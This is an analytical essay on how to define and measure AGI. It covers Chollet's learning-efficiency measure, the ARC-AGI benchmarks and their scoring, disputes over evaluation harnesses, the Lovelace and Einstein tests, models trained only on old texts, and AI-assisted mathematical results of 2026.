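A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that learning efficiency is all people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of it. The doubt seems justified. An elderly judge may take months to learn a new filing system and still see at once what is wrong with an argument. Most people would call the judge intelligent, although in Chollet's formula a lifetime of legal knowledge only increases the denominator. Psychologists in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll tradition distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from accumulated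 knowledge. Chollet's measure covers only fluid intelligence.

In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks based on this idea. ARC Prize once defined AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, but now defines it as one that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The words "any skill" add a breadth requirement that no single person could meet, since nobody can become a concert pianist, a surgeon and a chess grandmaster. It is also unclear whether physical skills such as juggling count.

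### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet's practical substitute for the formula was a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which a rule turns one grid into the other. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to hold each part of the formula constant. They require only "core knowledge", such as simple counting and the idea of an object, which children acquire by about the age of four. The test taker can practise only on the few examples given, and every puzzle follows a different rule.

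The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models did not do much better until developers trained them to reason at length before answering, and OpenAI's o3 made the breakthrough in December 2024. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but needed more steps of reasoning, so people took about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. The public version of o3 scored 3% on it, while the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 later reached 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the original puzzles and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

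Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles rather than from more efficient learning. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of such puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train it on the reasoning that worked. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say in *ARC Prize 2025* that this kind of overfitting is happening, though they cannot tell whether it is deliberate or how much it helps. Their evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of bare numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. The benchmark uses the same colour codes, but the prompt had not mentioned them. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but those could have been the public ones, which anyone may study.

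### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes a screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The prompt tells an AI model that it is playing a game and should win, but not the rules or what counts as winning. The designers also avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

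The games test four abilities:

- exploration, or getting information by trying things
- modelling, or turning what happened into rules that predict what will happen next
- goal-setting, or working out what to aim for
- planning and execution, or finding a series of moves and changing it when something unexpected happens

The early models were bad at these things. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays from May 2026. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 identified within six moves that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container before pouring. Both models kept mistaking the games for Tetris, Frogger or other familiar games. In a third case, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves while relying on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The theory worked well enough to pass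 that level but failed on the next, and Opus never recovered.

### How the scoring works

A player's score for each level depends on the number of moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this rule:

Level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the number the AI used. Moves stand in for experience, the E in Chollet's formula, because each move gives the player one more observation. Thinking time between moves does not affect the score. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for trial and error, so a model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%.

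Later levels count for more because players must combine what they learned in earlier ones. Suppose a game has five levels with a human baseline of 20 moves each.

| Level | AI's moves | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.64 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | Not finished | 0 | 5 |

The game score is (1 + 2 + 1.92 + 1 + 0) / 15, or about 39%. Even perfect play on the first four levels would have produced a score of only 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

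ARC Prize set the baseline by testing nearly 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, h is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. The baseline was originally the second-best player's number of moves, but ARC Prize switched to the median in April 2026 because one lucky early choice could set a standard that good reasoning alone could not match.

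ARC Prize's advertised human score of 100% on the benchmark means only that at least one person solved each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which total 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only two of 14 solved the hardest. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% under the official rules.

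These numbers support part of the complaint in *momom2's shortform* that the benchmark's rules guarantee a high human score and punish anything below it. The median person who finishes a hard level is better than the median person who tries it, so the comparison is closer to the "skilled adults" of the *Levels of AGI* framework than to adults in general. But the rules do not explain why AI scored below 1%. ARC Prize stops a model after five times the median number of human moves, so any level it finishes earns at least 4%. A total under 1% therefore means the model finished hardly any levels.

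### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose very quickly in the second half of 2026.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Standard |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
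| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not labelled |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not labelled |

Karten's *Continual Harness* gives the June figure, and ARC Prize's *Results* gives the November ones. *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so it presumably shows each model's best result in either harness.

Models that do well on the older puzzles can still fail at the games. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 in October 2026 and 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3. Working out a rule from given examples is evidently a different skill from finding the examples oneself.

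ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the games' levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in its own compact algebra, such as a reminder to extend one mechanism to length 3 and then retract another to length 2. The best models tend either to misunderstand a game completely or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could solve the games.

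### The dispute over the harness

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize kept scores from specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard and set up a separate community leaderboard for them, because it had seen how misleading they could be. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, told Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that he would accept anything a company sells to all its customers behind its API, the interface through which they use a model, but not instructions that somebody had added in front of it to help with the games.

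In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official harness handicapped models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that after each move the harness threw away the model's private reasoning and kept only its past moves and short notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest moves too. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

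Chollet answered in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that general settings available to every customer are acceptable, but harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark are not. He was willing to accept harder comparisons between companies with different settings, as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize has since reported two kinds of result, one from its Standard harness and one from the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the hidden reasoning and uses the company's own method of compaction.

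In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter with reasoning off, but only 62.7% using the Standard harness with reasoning at the maximum setting, so the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. But the adapter contains no information about the games. It lets the model remember what it has seen and thought, so the moves and ideas are still the model's own.

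Another odd result supports this reading. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did better with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), probably because without a private channel it reasoned in its replies, which the harness keeps.

The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. It also tests whether a model can identify what it will need to remember, which GPT-6 Astra evidently didn't do very well. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness. But ARC Prize defines AGI by whether a system learns as efficiently as a person, and the adapter is the fairer test of that because people remember their reasoning too.

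Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. Constantin notes that many reports do this, including one from the same outlet, by setting GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With retained reasoning and compaction, it rose from 38.3% to 99.9%, but the 38.3% is for the public games and the 99.9% is for hidden games. ARC Prize's paper says the public games are easier than the hidden ones, while its testing policy says they are harder, but the newer model was much better whichever is right.

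Results on the public games deserve little weight. A special harness called Tycho scored 100% on them in July, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, five weeks before GPT-6 Astra came out. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves.

### Is a perfect score AGI?

ARC Prize says that a high score on its games does not show that a system is AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite end, unlike most of what people have to learn. By this reasoning, a low score is still enough to show that a system is not AGI.

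This position predates the high scores. In spring 2026, when every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the benchmark, told Push to Talk that a saturated benchmark would not mean AGI. Chollet had already written in December 2024 that people will know AGI has arrived when they can no longer create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. ARC Prize makes new benchmarks because of this criterion, each as an attempt to find such tasks.

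The charge of moving the goalposts is therefore mostly wrong, but ARC Prize gave critics a reason to make it. In April 2026, the foundation introduced its human results with the sentence "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human". It then said that AGI did not exist yet and called the data "the receipt". Readers could reasonably expect the verdict to change once AI beat the people in that data. Unlike Gary Marcus, whose bet lists ten fixed requirements, Chollet has set a criterion that nobody can confirm has been met. If designers stop finding suitable tasks, there may be none to find, or the designers may have run out of ideas. ARC Prize could make the criterion more useful by saying in advance how many people would have to search without success, and for how long, before it treated the criterion as met.

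The foundation is also considering tests of self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Both may be worth measuring, but most people find them hard, so failing the tests would not count against a system under Chollet's 2024 criterion.

A participant in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that models would do well on ARC-AGI-3, that Chollet would say the companies had gamed it, and that he would then release ARC-AGI-4. Models did do well, but ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's result a "step-function change" and real progress towards generalization.

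Chollet's own expectations have changed considerably. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises his earlier view that much of language models' apparent progress came from people patching their weak points by hand. He favoured combining them with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that solves the problem. After reasoning models did well on ARC-AGI-1, he accepted that they had some fluid intelligence, and in August 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now expected AGI in about five years instead of ten. In February 2026 he guessed that ARC-AGI-3 would last about a year, or less if companies targeted it, and it lasted just over five months. Donkers had been further off, expecting only a completely new kind of system to solve it.

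Leading models took about six years to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-1, a little over a year on ARC-AGI-2 and five months on ARC-AGI-3. If this trend continues, models will soon solve a benchmark in less time than it takes to design it and test hundreds of people on it.

### Data and computing

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach complains that AI models need vastly more data and computing than people do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, so the ratio is about 100,000 to one. Children also learn from what they see, but children born blind still learn to talk and reason. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so evolution cannot have stored an equivalent amount of data in the genes.

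A system whose training was extremely wasteful could still score highly on Chollet's measure for what it learns afterwards, because the terms for priors (P) and experience (E) count only information that helps with the task being tested. If a model is trained on every book about French history and then tested on an unfamiliar game, the books add nothing to either term.

Whether Bach's complaint counts against a claim of AGI depends on whether the comparison includes training. ARC Prize compares a trained model with adults, who also have decades of experience. That is the right comparison for judging how quickly a finished system can learn something new. Judging whether engineers have found a way of learning as efficient as a child's requires comparing the whole training process with a childhood, and on that comparison AI is still far behind. This inefficiency matters less in practice than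 the ratio suggests, because a company can train a model once and then copy it, while each person has to be taught separately.

The need for data matters more where little data exists, as with a rare disease or the habits of one small firm. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that reasoning models could reliably automate a task only if their training covered the relevant knowledge and something could check the answers. The later scores on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against the first condition, since the games require almost no outside knowledge. They don't test the second, because a game shows the player when a level is complete.

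Even the evidence on the first condition is incomplete, because developers may have trained their models on thousands of similar games, which would make the hidden ones more familiar than they look. ARC Prize asks companies whether they have trained for its tests, but relies on their answers.

The benchmark does not count computing in its score but reports the cost separately. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses, so the model cost about 27 times as much. If computing costs for a fixed task fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the model's cost would match the human testers' in about two and a half years. The gap is far wider when the model's cost is compared with the cost of the brain's energy use. ARC Prize puts the electricity equivalent at less than a tenth of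 a cent per game, although that compares a retail price with the cost of energy alone.

An employer would care about the $342, but it seems less important for deciding whether a system can learn like a person. Nobody would think a student less intelligent for attending an expensive university. A high price limits only how often anyone can afford the learning, whereas the amount of experience a learner needs limits what it can learn at all.

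### Learning that lasts

ARC Prize uses the term "continual learning" for carrying lessons from one level of a game to the next. Most researchers use it to mean that a system keeps gaining skills over months of use without losing the old ones. Neither harness tests this, because both keep a model's notes or reasoning only until the game ends. The human testers played about nine games in a session, so they could at least learn that the first level is usually a tutorial.

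One reason not to require lasting learning for AGI is that people can lose this ability and remain intelligent. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison, known in research as H.M., could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events, yet his scores on intelligence tests stayed normal. He could still reason about whatever was in front of him, much as a model can reason about the text it has been given.

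But Molaison could not have trained as a lawyer, and ARC Prize's definition requires the ability to learn any skill a human can. People who solved one of the games typically took about eight minutes. A profession may take 5,000 hours to learn, nearly 40,000 times as long, and each week's learning builds on the weeks before. The requirement to learn "any skill" therefore already includes lasting learning, and a perfect score on eight-minute games provides little evidence of that ability.

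It is less clear that the learning has to change the model itself. Developers can let a model write notes and read them later, and Karten's harness goes further by improving its own instructions as it plays. Notes work well for facts and procedures that someone can put into words, but badly for skills such as hearing that an engine is about to fail, which a mechanic learns from thousands of examples and can hardly describe. Long notes also take time to read, and the model has to find the right one. If written memory turned out to be enough for nearly every job, there would be little reason to require changes to the model's internal settings, because the definition concerns what a system can learn, not where it stores the result.

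ARC Prize could test some of this with its existing games. Its testers played each game only once, but it could invite them back after a month, with many other games in between, and count how many fewer moves they need the second time. A model could take the same test with whatever memory its developer provides. The test could also include new games that reuse an old rule in a different setting.

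## AGI as producing new ideas and methods

Some definitions of AGI require a system to produce ideas or methods that it did not get from people, because a system could learn every existing skill as quickly as a person and still never produce a new idea. Ada Lovelace raised this issue in 1843, when she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

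### The Lovelace Test

In 2001, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci turned this remark into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They thought the Turing test rewarded trickery, because the programmers who tried to pass it knew they were only fooling the judges. A system passes their test if its designer cannot explain how it produced something and the system can repeat the process, which rules out a hardware fault as the cause.

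This test was demanding when most programs followed hand-written rules, because a designer with enough time could trace any output back to them. Language models pass almost by default, because their developers usually cannot trace how a model arrived at an output. Both a limerick and a wrong answer in arithmetic would count as original. If researchers later learned to trace the limerick, the model would fail the test without having changed. The test therefore measures how little designers understand a system more than how creative it is. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) makes the related point that a surprising result is not necessarily a creative one.

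The computer scientist Mark Riedl objected that the test had no clear or measurable parameters, according to R&D World. In his version, Lovelace 2.0, an evaluator asks for a creative work that meets certain constraints, such as a ghost story set in a tax office with a left-handed ghost. The evaluator does not have to judge whether the work is surprising. This version is easier to score, but current models can write such a story in seconds, and the story reveals little about whether they could come up with a new scientific theory.

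### Hassabis's Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, says in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* that an AGI should be able to invent scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. Programs can play Go at world-champion level, but Hassabis asks whether one could have invented Go or discovered relativity from the information Einstein had.

In February 2026 Hassabis turned the second example into a test. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as proposing to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it can derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be AGI. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* and 张's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026) give the same cutoff and target. But 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*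 (2026) gives a cutoff of 1901, and the target is Einstein's 1905 papers, which covered special relativity, the photoelectric effect, Brownian motion and E = mc². The 1911 version is better supported because it appears in the report that quotes Hassabis directly, though he may have used other dates on other occasions.

The cutoff date affects what the system has to discover. With the 1911 cutoff, it would already have special relativity and one of the main ideas behind general relativity, because Einstein had proposed in 1907 that uniform acceleration has the same effects as gravity. It would still have to realise that gravity is a curvature of space and time, and find the equations that relate this curvature to matter. Although the mathematics of curved spaces already existed, Einstein took another four years and needed help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. Max Abraham and Gunnar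 Nordström worked on gravity in the same years and came up with different theories.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses general relativity as its main example of a discovery that current AI could not make. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction derives a rule from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising result. Einstein could not have relied on induction, because Newton's theory had only one known anomaly, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit. He also could not have deduced his starting assumptions, because deduction needs assumptions to start from. Zahavy concludes that language models could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but are "structurally incapable" of inventing them, and suggests giving models a simulated physical world in which to do thought experiments.

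The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Einstein does seem to have had too little data for induction. But a model that traces an error message to the line of code that caused it is already explaining a surprising result. If models have a structural limit, it must be on finding new rules of nature, not on explanation in general, and one historical case cannot show that such a limit exists.

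### Models trained on old texts

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a current model to forget everything after a date such as 1911 does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on a question only indirectly. Researchers therefore have to train a new model from scratch, using only texts written up to that date.

One of the largest such models is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). That is a little under 2% of what Meta used for Llama 3. The quality of the text was also a problem because software had to read it from scanned pages. In controlled experiments, a model trained on text read this way learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. More accurate modern software did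 not solve the problem because it sometimes inserted modern facts.

Later information still reached talkie, including facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. A wrongly dated book or a new introduction to an old one is enough to let it in. Talkie's developers also used a modern Claude model to judge its answers during conversation training, and an earlier version came out of that training writing numbered lists like those on a modern website. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to measure such leaks using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can correctly answer questions about events after its cutoff, its training probably included later material. Correct answers about earlier events do not prove that the training was free of later material, since they may come from a modern history book.

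The results so far are modest. Given a few example programs in Python, a language invented some 60 years after its cutoff, talkie wrote simple one-line programs. In the best case, it turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests some grasp of how to reverse an operation, which is much less than discovering relativity would require.

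The independent researcher Michael Hla tested Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on texts from before 1900, on physics. 张 reports that Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about an elevator that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model mostly imitated the style of old physics. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which resembles Einstein's idea of light quanta. But Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and books from before 1900 discuss that theory at length. People who know the right answer can also easily see hints of it in a vague one. Hla had also already given the model part of the discovery of general relativity by supplying the elevator thought experiment.

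A fair test would need at least the following:

- a large collection of reliably dated texts, in German and French as well as English, because Einstein and his colleagues mostly did not publish in English
- a description of the scientific problem that does not hint at the solution
- a way to request experiments and receive the results that scientists of the time could have obtained
- limits on time and computing, and a single final answer, so that nobody can pick the one good theory from 10,000 bad ones
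- several discoveries, chosen by people outside the company, since success with one might be luck

The first requirement may be the hardest to meet. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If such a model failed to find general relativity, that would be weak evidence of what the systems of late 2026 could do with the same knowledge. Developers might get further by teaching a model to reason on newly generated mathematics and puzzles that contain no later physics, but they would have to check these for hints of it too.

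*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests another approach, putting AI systems into artificial worlds with hidden laws to see whether they can find simple theories there. Nobody has written about these worlds, so the answers can't be in the systems' training data. The paper adds that if AI systems did well in artificial worlds and on historical tests but still produced no new theories of real physics, the obstacle might be physics itself, because the remaining theories may be too complex or impossible to test.

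The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues did a simpler experiment of this kind. They gave a model data on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravitation. The model learned something from the data, but it produced a different law of gravity for each system, each with its own errors, rather than finding Newton's. This is good evidence that learning patterns in data does not automatically lead to a simple theory. However, the model was built for orbits, and a general model that can write programs and test its own hypotheses might do better.

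### Three grades of novelty

"New" can mean several things, and the history of relativity contains an example of each grade:

1. **Applying a known method to a new case.** Astronomers had discovered Neptune by working out what was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. When Mercury's orbit also turned out to be slightly off, they looked for another hidden planet and named it Vulcan.
2. **Combining known methods in a new way.** Einstein and Grossmann used a geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had introduced in 1854, to describe gravity.
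3. **Creating a new concept or question.** Before 1905, physicists already had much of the mathematics of special relativity. It included a quantity that Henri Poincaré and others regarded as a "fictitious time", as Zahavy recounts. Einstein took it to be time itself, so that two clocks can disagree without either being wrong.

These grades measure how much an idea differs from what already existed, not how difficult or useful it is. The search for the planet Vulcan took skill, but Vulcan does not exist. A child who makes up a game with pointless rules has created something new, even if nobody else wants it.

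The boundary between combining existing ideas and producing new ones is also blurred. Describing gravity as the curvature of spacetime combined existing physics and mathematics, but it also gave physicists a new concept of gravity. Similarly, every proof can be broken down into known logical steps. Anyone judging whether an idea is new has to decide how much of it was already in the literature, and experts may disagree.

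Even recognising a new concept can be hard without hindsight. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment with a fairly small language model that OpenAI released in 2025. In three historical cases and two invented ones, the model had to decide which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's did, and which preserved the old view, as Lorentz's did. With the original names, it chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced the names but kept the statistics on how well each theory fitted, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing.

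Without the names, the model answered every relativity trial correctly because it could recognise the formula whatever the symbols were called, but it got only 17 of 48 trials right in the other four cases. It had evidently relied on recalling how each case ended. A larger model might do better, but the experiment shows why a model's fluent explanation of Einstein's originality is poor evidence that it could have been original in his place.

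### The mathematics of 2026

AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026. These results are much better evidence of originality than anything from models trained on old texts. The grades in this table are tentative.

| Result | What was new | What people supplied | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved | Links between distant fields, with some small new concepts | The question and the ideas that the system combined | 2, with a little of 3 |
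| Jacobian conjecture disproved | A formula that nobody had found | The question and the prompting | 1 or 2 |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown under an outside force | A complete proof | The question, earlier constructions and some direction | 2 |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | A faster algorithm than most experts thought possible | The question | Uncertain |
| Riemann hypothesis proved | A proof | The question | Uncertain |

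#### Unit distances

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides one unit long, for example, form four such pairs. Erdős conjectured that as the number of points grows, the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture in May 2026.

Mullainathan, quoted by 张, calls the disproof real conceptual progress. The model introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than simply trying one possibility after another. Mullainathan adds that the disproof still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, so it was not the kind of unexpected leap that Einstein made. The disproof therefore belongs mainly in the second grade.

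#### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns formulas that move points in space using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a formula stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, the formula can be undone near any given point. The conjecture was that another formula of the same kind could then undo it everywhere.

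In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the company's Fable model. With u = 1 + xy, it is:

F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the result doesn't determine the starting point. A student can check this by hand in a few minutes.

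Finding the formula was much harder. In the blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao counts 1,299 coefficients that must all cancel for the determinant to be constant. A polynomial of this degree in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the three that make up the formula have only 360 to adjust. Tao therefore considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have found the formula by brute force.

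Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation, which Tao's post works through. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) comes from three such pairs, since any of its three factors can be the linear one. The cubic alone therefore does not determine which pair produced it. But if the linear factor's root differs from the quadratic's two roots, a small change cannot mix them up, so the multiplication can be undone close to any particular pair. A counterexample needs both properties. The last step is to show that a suitable slice of this space of polynomials is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why that works.

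Everything in this explanation is familiar, but Fable may have reached the formula in a different way. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* contrasts the result with the unit distance disproof and suggests that the difficulty lay in finding a good way to search an enormous number of possible formulas. If so, Fable may have found a new formula without using a new method. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with the work that led to the formula.

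#### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The proofs about fluid flow built on several years of human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been constructing flows that break down under an outside force. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster extended this work to several equations, including those for a fluid without friction. Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup* describes how they went through many rounds with language models to get the details right. Buckmaster stated that the basic idea came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, not from a language model. Tao thought at the time that the method might not be far from a solution for the Navier–Stokes equations too.

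OpenAI published its proof for those equations on 8 September, after the run with about 10,000 agents. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the two months before could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the flow can break down even without an outside force.

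The dispute affects how much originality to attribute to OpenAI's system. Hearing that an approach works is valuable even without details, because it saves months of trying others. If Buckmaster is right, people gave the agents an important part of their direction. If OpenAI is right, its agents and staff found more of that direction themselves, although the earlier published constructions were available to everyone. Both accounts are consistent with the second grade.

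#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem that involves choosing "true" or "false" for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that any method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than zero. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it, and Anthropic published a refutation of its own.

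For *n* = 100 variables, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. If the exponent were the square root of *n* instead, the figure would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The real algorithm may be much slower than that, but its exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*.

Anthropic says its model found the core of the algorithm without human input, which makes this the clearest case of a system working alone. But a result can overturn what experts believed without introducing a new concept. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This may mean the main idea was close to existing knowledge, though good new ideas often look simple in hindsight.

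A problem's fame does not determine how original its solution is. The Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann proposed in 1859 and which has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI in November 2026. A proof could connect existing theories in an unexpected way or create a new one, and mathematicians have to study its method to determine which.

### Do machines only do well where a program can check the answer?

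Mathematics suits AI because a program can check a proof, whereas biologists have no comparable way to check a new theory of ageing. An AI system working on mathematics can try an enormous number of ideas and keep only those that pass, and developers can use the successes to train the next model.

This explains why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, but it does not make the results unoriginal. A checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but the system still has to find which idea to try next, and Tao's count of coefficients shows how little blind trial and error would have achieved. Physics has checks too. In November 1915 Einstein used his new theory to calculate the shift in Mercury's orbit and got the observed value, about 43 seconds of arc per century, without adjusting anything.

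New concepts, the third grade, are harder to check automatically. Riemann's geometry was logically sound in 1854, but so are many definitions that nobody has ever used. Its importance for physics became clear only 61 years later, and no program could have detected it in 1854. Systems that learn from automatic checks may therefore get much better at the first two grades without improving as much at the third.

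### Speed without a spark

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that OpenAI's Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster. He finds it useful because it lets him get more done, but he thinks it lacks a creative spark.

Goertzel says that he could do everything Astra does, but a person could also do everything a pocket calculator does. He doesn't say that Astra can do everything he does, only faster, which would meet most performance-based definitions because he has worked on AI for decades. His remark also reflects one person's use of one model. If it applies to AI in general, it is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results, since mathematicians had worked on some of those problems for decades without success. They might have succeeded eventually, but by that standard almost any discovery, including Einstein's, would count only as doing faster what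 others could have done.

The remark makes more sense as a description of daily work. A user supplies the goal, rejects weak suggestions and notices when something odd deserves attention. A model that never does these things may seem to lack a spark even if it carries out the user's plans very well.

### Who chooses the problem?

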